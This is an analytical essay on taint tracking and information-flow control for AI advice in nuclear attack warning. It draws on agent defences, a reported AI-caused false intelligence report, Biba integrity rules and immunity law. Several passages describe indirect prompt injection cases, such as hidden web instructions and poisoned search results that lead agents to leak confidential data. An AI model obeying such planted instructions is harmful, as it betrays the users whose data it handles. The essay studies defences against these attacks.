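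Software tests have shown that information-flow control can make an AI agent worse at completing tasks. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built such an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and web search to carry out tasks. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the content that an agent reads contains planted instructions. With information-flow control switched on, the main attack never succeeded, but the agent's baseline score for completing tasks fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. On a version of the benchmark in which tasks run over several requests, attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and the baseline score fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent.

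Most of the loss came from rejecting legitimate work. The integrity checks blocked plans in which an important action depended on outside information, and many ordinary tasks require such plans. An agent cannot pay an invoice, for example, without relying on the invoice. An attack assessment also has to rely on outside information, so the checks would probably block legitimate work at a warning centre too, although the percentages would not carry over.

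Marking too little is harder to notice than marking too much, because people complain when excessive marking blocks their work, whereas missing marks come to light only if someone investigates. The losses also build up along a chain. If each handover loses the mark 6.5 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of AI-derived items will look like ordinary reports after three handovers.

These drawbacks suggest using different rules at different distances from the decision. Staff close to the decision should trace every item back to its source, because a missed mark is most dangerous there and few enough documents arrive to make this practical. Further away, a record of which AI messages went into each document is more useful than a warning, because nobody has to act on the record until the document is about to affect something important.

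### Controlling what a language model reads

Language models pose much the same difficulty as human readers. They take in trusted and untrusted text together, and no one can tell from the output which words shaped it. Older trackers such as TaintDroid can follow values through a phone's memory because a program moves data in definite steps. But Cai and colleagues point out that a language model may summarise, translate or absorb a text without repeating any of it. The model also has no visible "if" statement, because any branching happens inside the network's weights.

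Agent designers worry mostly about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. An AI adviser on nuclear decisions raises a broader problem, since its output is untrusted even when nobody has attacked it. The defences against prompt injection are still instructive because they limit the effects of a model that nobody can fully inspect.

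FIDES, a system from 2025, takes the most cautious approach by labeling everything the model has read as a single unit. Girrens and Wang explain that it keeps one label for secrecy and one for trust on the model's context, meaning all the text currently in front of it. FIDES combines each new item's label with the context's. Before the model uses a tool, FIDES checks the tool's policy against the context's label and the labels on the data the model is about to send, and it blocks calls that break the policy.

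This catches implicit flows, because it doesn't matter which sentence influenced the model. It also produces label creep within one conversation, since a single untrusted web page lowers the label on everything the model does next. FIDES can therefore keep such text out of the main context by having a separate, quarantined model read it and return an answer of a restricted type, such as yes, no or a number. An attacker who controls the text can make the answer wrong but cannot insert a new instruction into it.

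Restricting the type works well against hijacking but much less well against bad advice, because it limits how many different answers the AI can give without limiting how strongly each one affects the decision. If the question is "Does this look like a first strike?", a one-word answer still contains everything that changed the duty officer's decision when S was ambiguous.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates control from data. One model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a program listing the steps to take. A quarantined model processes the untrusted material but cannot change the program. Because the first model never receives the results of those steps, a malicious email cannot add or reorder them.

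The email can still supply a false value. If the plan is to read an invoice and pay the account it names, a forged invoice redirects the money without changing the plan. To address this, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which values it accepts. Girrens and Wang note that the guarantee then depends on people writing every policy correctly. Their system, SPA, also fixes the plan first, but it checks labels through the whole plan, including its branches, before any tool runs. It also keeps the labels on stored results, so an untrusted document is still marked as untrusted when it is used later.

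A warning centre could borrow the idea of fixing the plan first. Its staff might decide in advance that an ambiguous satellite report always leads to a second radar reading and then a comparison with a third sensor, whatever the AI has written. The AI could not then persuade them to skip a step, but it could still affect how they interpret the results.

### Looking for influence after the event

These designs all control an agent while it works. NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, examines the agent's log afterwards to try to establish which untrusted inputs influenced which actions. It uses the log, including the agent's written intermediate reasoning, to build a graph of where each piece of information came from and where it went. For each sensitive action, it first looks for content that survived from the source, checking for both shared words and similar meaning so that it can detect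 paraphrases. If it finds none, it removes the suspect source or replaces it with neutral text, and assesses whether the agent would still have acted.

To evaluate the tool, they created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 real agent frameworks. Three of their examples show the range of flows:

- A web page contains a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in a memo, reworded. The agent does so, and none of the original wording survives.
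- A poisoned search result describes a false compliance procedure. The agent sends its research to the attacker's address when it would normally have run some code. The search result affected which tool the agent chose, so looking for copied content would not explain the choice.
- An agent stores a confidential forecast in its memory on the first day, and on the fourth day it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report.

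NeuroTaint detects all three cases. According to Cai and colleagues, FIDES flags the first only because there is a path from a web page to a memo, so it would flag a harmless memo too. It misses the second case, and it misses the third because its labels disappear when the session ends.

Across the benchmark, about 92 per cent of the flows NeuroTaint reported were real (a precision of 0.921), and it missed about 6.5 per cent of the real flows (a recall of 0.935). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds for each unit of the agent's activity, and each query in the second test used an average of 457 tokens, or a few hundred words.

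The comparison needs some care. Cai and colleagues designed TaintBench around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was meant to find, because no existing benchmark labelled them. FIDES is designed to block unsafe actions and is meant to treat even harmless paths as suspect, so a low detection score does not mean it fails at that task. The stronger finding is that an auditor can recover many implicit flows that leave no copied text. A miss rate of 6.5 per cent would be too high to support a claim that no AI material had reached a nuclear decision, and NeuroTaint finds a flow only after the action has taken place. It seems better suited to reviewing exercises, where reviewers have days to work and a missed flow is not fatal.

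An audit also needs records, and agent developers do not yet keep very good ones. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain from source to result, and few of the systems are reported to protect their logs from alteration.

Their survey also distinguishes evidence that influences a conclusion from evidence that supports it, which matters for intelligence reports. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. Citations are meant to record support, while a taint label records influence. If a chatbot persuaded an analyst, who then found a radar report to cite, the analyst's document would have correct footnotes but no trace of the AI.

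### Rerunning the reader

NeuroTaint's second test resembles an approach called permissive analysis, which tries to reduce label creep instead of detecting attacks. The usual rule labels an output if any of its inputs was labelled. Permissive analysis reruns the model without a labelled input, and if the output stays essentially the same, it does not inherit that input's label. An agent that read 20 pages and made no use of the one that was AI-derived would then not have to label everything it wrote afterwards.

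Rerunning the model with AI-derived inputs removed one at a time can miss their combined influence. If two AI-derived reports both predict a first strike, removing either one may leave the model's answer unchanged, even though together they determined it. Removing all the AI-derived inputs at once avoids this mistake.

Comparing one run with the AI-derived report to one run without it can also miss the report's influence by chance. Suppose a model recommends confirmation 20 per cent of the time without the report and 65 per cent with it. The two runs will give the same recommendation 41 per cent of the time, despite the report's large influence. The software therefore has to run both versions many times and compare how often each recommendation appears.

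All of this depends on restoring the model to the state it was in before it read the input. For a language model, this mainly requires storing the exact version of the model, its settings, the prompt and every document it retrieved. An organisation that uses a commercial chatbot may be unable to restore the earlier state if the provider has since changed the model.

However good the records are, an officer cannot be restored to their state before seeing the AI's message, because they will still remember it. A supervisor could ask the officer whether the AI's assessment made a difference, but the answer would only be the officer's theory of what happened. Therefore, neither permissive analysis nor NeuroTaint's second test can be carried out on the person who made a particular decision. How to label that person's judgment is a separate question from how to label the documents.

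Methods that do not rely on reruns are easier to apply to staff work. Staff can label documents, keep the labels on their stored notes, and set the steps of an assessment before they read any AI output. An organisation can also imitate the quarantined model by having one analyst read A and send the duty officer only the answers to a fixed list of questions. Unlike the model, the analyst might also talk to the officer directly, so the arrangement needs rules about conversations as well as documents.

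### The report on the Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how ordinary staff work can obscure the AI origin of material. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed it that September. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

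Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes CNN's findings in detail. The table lists each reported step with the label that taint tracking would have required.

| Reported step | Label required |
| --- | --- |
| The analyst enters information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot | Whatever label the information already had |
| The chatbot combines open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentifies the cargo | Untrusted, because an AI produced the identification |
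| The analyst uses AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report | Still untrusted |
| The report circulates through the military | Still untrusted, and visibly so to every reader |
| Forces prepare to board the ship | The sink, where someone should check the label |
| Officials examine the report and discover the use of AI | The officials recover the label by hand |

The label was most likely lost at the third step. This is an inference, because the published accounts do not state whether the report carried any notice that AI had helped write it. But officials learned of the AI's role only when they looked into the report's origins, so they had either overlooked any such notice or never received one. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a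 conventional intelligence product. The first use of AI introduced the error, and the second probably removed the visible signs that might have led a reader to question it.

The officials recovered the label by working backwards from the sink to the source. They had one report to check and barely enough time to do it before anyone boarded the ship. Officers who receive a missile warning may have a few minutes to trace several reports, some of which may have passed through three rounds of summaries.

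Most of this account rests on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's breakdown of which sources support which details. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were in the air. A single source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and Ynet adds that it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters in Hawaii where the manifest information originated, responded to CNN's requests for comment.

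Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter relies on public reports and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, so the letter does not independently confirm the story. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. The outline of the incident is plausible and has several sources, but the account is not detailed enough to show which safeguard failed.

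Automatic labels might have prevented the near miss if the analyst used a government system that labelled its output and a formatting tool that preserved the label. But if the analyst copied text from a commercial chatbot into an official template, a tracker on the government network would have treated the text as human work because an analyst with a clearance had entered it. A compulsory field in the template for listing the passages that depended on AI would close part of this gap, but only when analysts knew which passages those were and reported them honestly.

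A label would have given readers a reason to ask for the manifest, though it would not have revealed that the identification was wrong. How many readers would have asked depends on how common such labels were. Schuler notes that in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force, and that its organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. If most reports in such a force carry an AI label, one more will not stand out. A label that read "the identification of the cargo comes from a chatbot, and nobody has compared it with the manifest" would have been much harder to ignore.

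Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question the origins of their data long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Her first point is a good reason to record the origin of every important claim, including those that people make without AI. If the report had said that a named analyst guessed what the cargo was without checking, readers would have had just as much reason to ask for the manifest.

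## What happens once a person has read both kinds of information

Taint tracking labels documents, but a person makes the attack assessment. Once the duty officer has read both S, the sensor report, and A, the language model's assessment, someone has to decide how to label the officer, because that label determines whether decision D counts as trusted. Computer scientists wrote rules for this in the 1970s and 1980s. The rules work reasonably well for programs, but each has an unwelcome result when the reader is a person.

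### Biba's rules at the duty officer's desk

Biba set out several of these rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. The rules mostly govern programs that read and write files, but a program takes its level of trust from the person it works for, so they can apply to people too. Biba defines observing information as testing it in a way that leaves the observer in one of several distinct states. An officer who reads A and then leans towards expecting an attack has observed it in this sense.

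L(x) is the level of a person or document, where 2 means trusted and 1 means untrusted. S is at level 2 and A is at level 1. The officer starts at level 2 because nobody below that level may write D.

In this notation, the strict rule that bars the officer from reading A is

L(document) ≥ L(reader)

for any document the reader opens. The rule protects D completely and leaves the state with no advice. It has one practical merit, which is that a refused request does no damage: the officer stays at level 2 and carries on working.

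The low-water-mark rule allows the officer to read anything, but adjusts the officer's level each time:

L(officer afterwards) = min(L(officer before), L(document))

Reading S leaves the officer at level 2, but reading A lowers the officer to level 1, and nothing the officer reads later can raise that level. Biba proved that under this rule no chain of readers and writers can raise information above its original level. The chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship's cargo would therefore have stayed untrusted after passing through an analyst and a template.

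The drawback is that the officer can no longer make any trusted decision, including decisions unrelated to A. An officer who read an AI summary about fishing boats at 3:00 could not confirm a missile attack at 3:30. The MITRE report describes the rule as having "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can disable itself by reading the wrong file and can only recover by being restarted. Restarting a program clears its memory. The nearest equivalent for an officer is to hand over to a colleague who has not read A, but this is awkward because the rule also stops anyone at level 1 from calling on someone at level 2.

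A warning centre could run out of such colleagues quickly. Suppose it has eight qualified officers, and each has a 30 per cent chance per hour of reading something derived from an AI. After four hours, each officer has a 24 per cent chance of still being at level 2. On average, only about two of the eight could then make a trusted decision, and there is an 11 per cent chance that none could. These figures assume that the officers read different things at different times. In a crisis, the same AI-derived summary would probably reach all of them together, so the centre would be unable to confirm an attack just when it needed to, and the rule would violate the "always" half of surety.

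Biba also described a ring policy, which lets people read anything without changing their integrity level. The reader then has to check untrusted material before relying on it. Biba expected engineers to verify that a program's checks work, but nobody can verify an officer that way.

A further variant keeps a useful record of the lowest level of any information that could have affected each file, but enforces no limits. Biba noted that a detailed trace of what a program actually used could refine this record. For the duty officer, the entry would be "the officer had seen A before writing D".

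| Rule | May the officer read A? | Label on D afterwards | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict integrity | No | Trusted | No advice |
| Low-water mark | Yes | Untrusted | The officer cannot confirm any attack |
| Ring | Yes | Trusted | Nobody can verify the officer's checks |
| Audit only | Yes | Recorded as possibly affected | Nothing limits the influence |

According to slides from Purdue University, the ring policy is based on the assumption that readers can process bad inputs correctly, while the strict and low-water-mark rules are based on the assumption that what readers see may contaminate them. Choosing a rule for the duty officer therefore requires a psychological judgment about whether the officer can process bad inputs correctly.

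Biba did not need to answer that question, because he was mainly worried about sabotage. In his report, he bases a person's level on the same considerations as a security clearance, reasoning that someone trusted not to leak secrets is unlikely to tamper with data maliciously. This is a sensible way to protect against traitors, but it doesn't help when a loyal officer reads a mistaken assessment and believes it.

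### When the officer vouches for the decision

An obvious repair keeps the low-water-mark rule and adds an exception. The officer reads A, drops to level 1, makes decision D, and then signs a statement that D is based on S. The signature endorses D, which makes it trusted again.

The guarantee now depends on the officer's judgement, which A may have changed. When S is ambiguous, an officer persuaded by A that a first strike is under way will probably also think the satellite's flash is good evidence of one. If asked whether S alone supports the decision, the officer can sincerely say yes.

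Adding a second signature does not obviously help. If the second officer has also read A, both officers have the same problem. If the second officer has read only S, their opinion is free of A's influence, but then their decision is the one that should be labelled trusted, and the first officer's endorsement adds nothing to it. Endorsement can be worth more under suitable conditions, but a person's bare assurance that they were not influenced does not meet those conditions.

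### Walls between people

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed the Chinese Wall model with consultants in mind. It restricts people according to what they have already read. In *The Chinese Wall Policy*, Young gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines on product liability. Also advising United Airlines could breach confidentiality, but advising McDonald's would not.

The Chinese Wall model sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as airlines or banks. A consultant may start by reading the files of any company in a class, but after that may not read its competitors' files. Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice* describes the policy as a mix of free choice and mandatory controls, which needs labels that change as people read. In 1989, the UK Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls already had the authority of law.

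The model suits human readers better than Biba's rules do in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to forget what they have read. It controls what they may read next. Brewer and Nash designed it to protect secrets, but a warning centre could apply the same idea to trust by putting S and A in the same conflict class. An officer who had read either one could not then read the other.

The centre would have to stop letting officers choose which document to open first, since an officer who opened A first would be barred from the sensor report. It could assign one officer to each document. The officer assigned to S would then form a judgement without A's influence, as long as the two did not talk, share a logbook or watch each other's faces when a report came in.

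But someone has to combine the two officers' conclusions if the AI's advice is to be of any use. That might be a commander who hears "the sensors are ambiguous" from one officer and "the model predicts a first strike" from the other. The commander has then received both kinds of information, so the same problem arises at a higher level. Separating the officers can keep a particular judgement free of the AI's influence and show exactly where the two kinds of information are combined, but it can't produce a judgement that uses the AI's advice without being influenced by it.

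### Why nobody can trace the influence afterwards

If the state lets an officer read both documents, it cannot later test whether A made a difference by rerunning the officer's decision without A, as it could with a program. The officer's reasoning also leaves no log to inspect.

Even perfect statistics would not show whether the AI's message changed a particular officer's decision. Under the invented figures for an ambiguous S, 65 of 100 officers facing the same report would confirm an attack if the AI wrote "first strike", and 20 would if it wrote "exercise". At most 20 of the 65 would also have confirmed after "exercise", so the AI's choice of message made the difference for at least 45 of them, or 69 per cent. It could have made the difference for all 65, if the 20 who confirm after "exercise" would not have confirmed after "first strike".

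An investigator who knew both rates exactly could therefore say only that A was decisive in between 69 and 100 per cent of the confirmations, and could not say which ones. The record contains the same S, the same A and the same signed form whether A swayed the officer or the officer would have confirmed anyway.

The remaining option is to ask the officer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often cannot report what influenced them. In one of their studies, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. The study shows that a sincere denial can be wrong, though an attack assessment is a very different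 task, because officers have real reasons for their judgements and are trained to state them.

### Experiments on disregarding information

An officer might still be able to disregard A when told to, even if they can't describe how. Psychologists have tested this ability in several settings and found that it is only partial.

Part of the explanation is how memory works. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people usually infer where a memory came from, using qualities such as how much they can see or hear in it, rather than retrieving a tag that names the source. Sometimes they infer wrongly. A person therefore has to reconstruct later the label that a taint tracker attaches when the data arrive.

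In *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details* (1990), Lindsay tested whether people can disregard information they have been told is wrong. Participants watched slides of a theft and listened to an account of it that included false details. Before the memory test, he told them that the account was wrong and not to use it in their answers. When they had heard the account straight after the slides and took the test two days later, they still reported some of the false details as things they had seen. When they heard the account two days after the slides and shortly before the test, they could keep its details out of their answers.

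The warning therefore worked when the two sources were easy to tell apart. The duty officer would read S and A minutes apart at the same desk, which resembles the condition where the sources were hard to tell apart, although the officer would decide within minutes rather than days. Separating the two documents in time, place and format might help the officer remember which document each claim came from. The officer could still be persuaded by A, even while remembering that it came from an AI.

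Research on corrected misinformation comes closer to that problem. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). Corrections removed most of a false claim's effect, but a correlation of about 0.05 remained between seeing the claim and later beliefs. That is a difference of about five percentage points if half the participants see the claim and opinion is evenly divided. The remaining effect was larger when the claim came from a credible source or had been repeated before the correction. Both conditions would apply to an AI adviser that is usually right and whose assessments are repeated in several reports.

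Jurors are in an even more similar position when a judge tells them to ignore something they have already heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), by Nancy Steblay and three colleagues, pooled 48 studies of this kind of instruction, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

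The reason people are given for ignoring information affects how well they ignore it, as Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (1997). Their mock jurors read about a murder trial in which a wiretap had recorded the defendant confessing. Those told to ignore the recording because it was barely audible voted much like people who had never heard of it. Those told to ignore it because the police had obtained it illegally were more likely to convict. People seem able to discount information they think is unreliable, but find this much harder when they think the information is true and only the rules forbid using it.

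This is a problem for an "untrusted" label, because the label does not mean that A is false. An officer who has seen the model get things right for months is in the same position as the jurors given the illegal wiretap evidence. If supervisors could honestly say that A was worthless in this case, the officer might be able to ignore it, but then there would have been no reason to supply it.

Labelling text as AI-written appears to do even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly 95 per cent of the participants who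 saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved. Nobody asked the participants to disregard the message, so the experiment does not test whether such an instruction would work.

All of these studies used members of the public or students with little at stake. Trained officers might do better, though they might do worse with only eight minutes to decide. The results with corrections and explanations suggest that good instructions can make the remaining influence fairly small, perhaps small enough for some states to accept, but do not show that instructions can eliminate it.

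### The rule against using compelled testimony

American courts have had to decide what counts as proof that a person who heard forbidden material did not use it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that the government may not force people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. Prosecutors can overcome a refusal to testify by granting "use immunity", a promise not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the person who gives it.

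In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–2 that this promise is enough to override a refusal to testify. The challengers had objected that nobody could identify all the subtle ways the testimony might help a later prosecution. The majority responded by placing the burden of proof on the government. Once defendants show that they testified under immunity about matters related to the case, prosecutors must prove that their evidence comes from a source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony". Prosecutors can't meet this burden just by denying any taint or showing that they acted in good faith.

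Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that it was futile to expect anyone to enforce such a ban. He preferred an older and broader form of immunity, under which the government may not prosecute the witness at all for the matters in the testimony. He quoted Justice William Brennan's point that courts then never have to trace whether anyone used the testimony. This immunity resembles the low-water-mark rule, because the government loses its power to prosecute those matters once it hears the testimony. The majority's rule lets the government hear the testimony and still prosecute if it can prove that the testimony did not influence the prosecution.

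The parallel with the duty officer is fairly close. The compelled testimony is like A, a witness who has heard it is like the officer, and that witness's evidence in court is like D. The legal standard is the strictest of the possible limits because it forbids any use of the compelled testimony, not just excessive use. It applies whether or not the testimony is true.

### What the court demanded in Oliver North's case

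Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council staff, was at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 he testified to Congress for six days under use immunity, live on national television. A jury convicted him on three charges in May 1989, and an appeals court vacated the convictions in July 1990, according to *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993), a summary of the prosecutor's final report.

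The prosecutor, Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh, had foreseen the problem. *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, a chapter of his office's final report, describes how his staff avoided the broadcasts and "canned" potential witnesses' testimony by recording their statements before North testified. They also told grand jury witnesses to answer only from their own knowledge and leave out anything they had first learned from immunized testimony.

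The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, found these precautions adequate. He established that prosecutors had known of all their important witnesses before Congress granted immunity. He accepted that North's testimony had probably refreshed the memories of many witnesses, but thought this harmless if they still testified truthfully. He saw no way to tell whether North's testimony had changed theirs without holding a "trial before the trial".

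In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the judges disagreed on nearly every point relevant here, but the majority held that a witness uses immunized testimony if it refreshes their memory, focuses their thoughts, organises their account or alters an earlier statement. Knowing where prosecutors found a witness is therefore not enough, because the content of the evidence also needs an independent source.

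The judges gave the example of a person who sees certain events, forgets them completely, and then remembers them while listening to the defendant's compelled testimony from the gallery. The memory is genuine, but the evidence would not exist without the testimony.

Many of the real witnesses had followed North's testimony, including officials at the Justice Department, the CIA and the White House. Some of these officials had studied and summarised it to prepare themselves or colleagues. One CIA lawyer had videotaped most of it and annotated the transcripts. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and a key prosecution witness, had asked to appear before Congress a second time after hearing North, and then revised his earlier account.

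The majority also ruled that Gesell's warnings to witnesses were not enough, accepting North's argument that people could not filter every answer by where they had learned the information. Reading the transcripts could not solve this problem, because a reader would recognise North's testimony only where a witness identified it as his. In information-flow terms, the appeals judges were worried about implicit flows, whereas Gesell had looked for explicit ones.

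They sent the case back for a hearing that would go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. For each witness, prosecutors had to show that neither the witness nor the questioner had made any use of North's testimony. The judges named two ways to do this:

- show that the witness never encountered the testimony;
- show that the evidence contains nothing that prosecutors had not recorded before the witness encountered it.

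The prosecution had to meet only the balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard in civil disputes, but the burden was heavy because it had to show no influence at all. If prosecutors failed to show this for any item, the court had to exclude that item unless the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt. That exception would cover something like the duty officer's "clear attack" cases, in which the decision is the same whatever A says.

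After the prosecutor asked for a rehearing, the judges issued a second opinion that November, also titled *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). They relaxed their earlier ruling by saying that prosecutors could try to meet the burden by any means, not only by recording testimony in advance. A witness who had glimpsed a newspaper headline, for instance, might be unaffected. They tightened the ruling by adding that the court should also ask whether the compelled testimony had motivated a witness to come forward. The judges predicted that some witnesses would be unable to say how exposure had affected them, and said that this uncertainty would count against the prosecution.

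McFarlane's testimony at the 1991 hearing supported the prediction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Influenced by North, McFarlane Testifies*, he insisted that the facts he had given at the trial came from his own knowledge and from documents. But he also said his responses "were colored by what I heard in Col. North's testimony", which he thought was inevitable. Gesell dismissed the case that September, after Walsh concluded that meeting the appeals court's requirements would be very difficult and enormously burdensome.

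### How far the standard reaches

Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented from both opinions. She pointed out that North's lawyers had not identified a single piece of tainted testimony, and warned that the majority's procedure would make it virtually impossible to try anyone Congress had immunized. In her dissent on the rehearing, *United States v. Oliver L. North*, she called it an unwarranted departure from existing law to demand that testimony be recorded in advance.

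Her first point is strong in ordinary disputes, where the person alleging a fault has to show it. But if influence leaves no trace, failing to find an example is weak evidence that there was none, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof. A state that claims A did not influence its duty officer faces the same choice. It can require critics to show that A influenced the officer, which they will rarely be able to do, or require itself to show that the officer decided independently, which will usually be just as hard.

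Courts also disagree about influence that never shows up in the evidence. In an earlier case that the North opinion discusses, a prosecutor had read three volumes of a defendant's compelled testimony without knowing that it was immunized. The appeals court held that he could not completely forget it and that prosecutors could not use it in any way. Other appeals courts allow a prosecution to go ahead even if the testimony slightly influenced the prosecutor's thinking, because otherwise mere exposure to it would give the defendant complete immunity. The North judges did not decide the question because they found that Walsh's staff had avoided significant exposure.

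The D.C. Circuit took the standard further in *U.S. v. Poindexter* (1991). John Poindexter, North's superior, had also testified to Congress under immunity, and a jury had convicted him on five counts. The trial judge had compared each witness's expected evidence with the statements prosecutors had recorded beforehand, and had questioned some witnesses at a hearing. One of them said Poindexter's testimony had strengthened his hazy recollection, but the judge let that witness testify anyway.

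North was now a witness against Poindexter, and he said he could not separate what he had lived through from what he had studied. The trial judge thought he was lying to protect a former colleague, but the appeals court reversed all five convictions. The majority reasoned that disbelieving North did not prove his memory was untainted, and the prosecution had no other evidence that it was. Chief Judge Abner Mikva objected that future defendants would need only "a well timed case of amnesia".

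The trial judge had also ruled that evidence could not have come from Poindexter's testimony if it contradicted that testimony or gave more detail. The D.C. Circuit rejected this, since hearing someone else's version can sharpen or change a memory even when the listener disputes it. Similarly, an officer who overrules A may still have been influenced by it. A may have determined which possibility the officer thought about, or made "not confirmed" feel like the bold choice.

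Walsh's office complained that the rulings invite sabotage, because witnesses who sympathise with a defendant can disqualify themselves by studying the defendant's testimony. A warning centre that followed the low-water-mark rule would have a similar weakness, because anyone who could show AI-written text to every officer on duty could leave the centre with nobody entitled to confirm an attack.

The comparison with criminal law is least helpful for deciding what to do when a judgement's independence can't be proved. A court can exclude the evidence or drop the case, and the appeals judges accepted that a guilty person might go free as a result. A state that receives a real missile warning still has to decide how to respond, and if it discards every judgement whose independence it can't prove, it may discard a correct one.

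### Why earlier testimony is easier to defend

Both methods that the North judges suggested avoid the need to examine anyone's thoughts. The first is to show that a person never received the protected information. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994), for example, the court reported a finding that one witness had not received the information before testifying, and so could not have passed it to the grand jury. A court can check whether someone received information with ordinary evidence about who met whom and who read what.

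The second method relies on the order of events. If prosecutors sealed a witness's statement on 1 July and the defendant first testified on 7 July, the testimony cannot have affected the statement. A court can then compare the witness's later testimony with the sealed statement, rather than ask the witness to separate one memory from another. Anything the witness repeats from the statement had a source independent of the defendant's testimony, so only new material needs another explanation.

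This protects only the recorded content. McFarlane complained about how he had portrayed the facts, and a witness can repeat a sealed statement word for word even after the defendant's testimony has changed which parts seem important. The person doing the checking also has to look at the record. North's lawyer told the appeals court that Gesell had never looked at the sealed statements, and the judges could not tell from the file how much weight to give them.

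The duty officer's equivalent is a judgement written down before opening A. That judgement would be much easier to defend than anything the officer said afterwards, but it would go out of date faster than a sealed witness statement, which stays relevant for years because it describes events that are over. An officer who records "not confirmed" at 03:00, reads A at 03:02 and receives a new radar track at 03:04 has no earlier judgement about that track, and will have to interpret it with A already in mind.

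## Setting rules for what AI material may count towards the decision

A duty officer who has read A cannot reliably vouch that D rests on S alone. But a state can decide in advance which parts of A may count towards D, so that endorsement depends on a written rule rather than on the officer's personal assurance. An official can write the rule months before an alert, when there is no AI message to sway anyone, and inspectors can later check whether staff followed it.

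Programmers have long written such rules for releasing secrets. A payroll system may have to publish the average salary without revealing anyone's pay, and a password checker gives away a little about the password each time it rejects a guess. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* sorts these rules by four questions: what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. It suggests that the same questions apply to endorsement.

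### Four questions for the duty officer

| | Question about a secret | Question about A | Possible answer for the duty officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What | Which part may get out? | Which part may count towards D? | The number of one sensor record |
| Who | Who controls the release? | Who decides that it counts? | An official who wrote the rule before A existed |
| Where | At what point does it get out? | At what point does it enter the decision? | One field on the officer's screen |
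| When | At what time, or after what event? | At what time, or after what check? | After the officer has read S, and for this alert only |

If a state endorsed all of A, the rule would limit nothing. Even a one-word verdict was enough to change D when S was ambiguous. A record number is a better candidate for endorsement because it contains no judgement about the adversary's intentions, and the officer can look up the record at its trusted source. Endorsing only record numbers excludes the model's explanation, which may be its most useful contribution if it describes a pattern across 20 records that no single record shows. A state that considers this too great a loss can endorse more of A and accept a weaker limit.

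Sabelfeld and Sands suggest a condition called robust endorsement, under which untrusted data should not influence the decision to endorse. An official who wrote the rule before A existed meets this condition, but a duty officer who has read A may not. If the centre still had a colleague who had not read A, that person would also meet the condition and could handle cases that the rule's author did not foresee.

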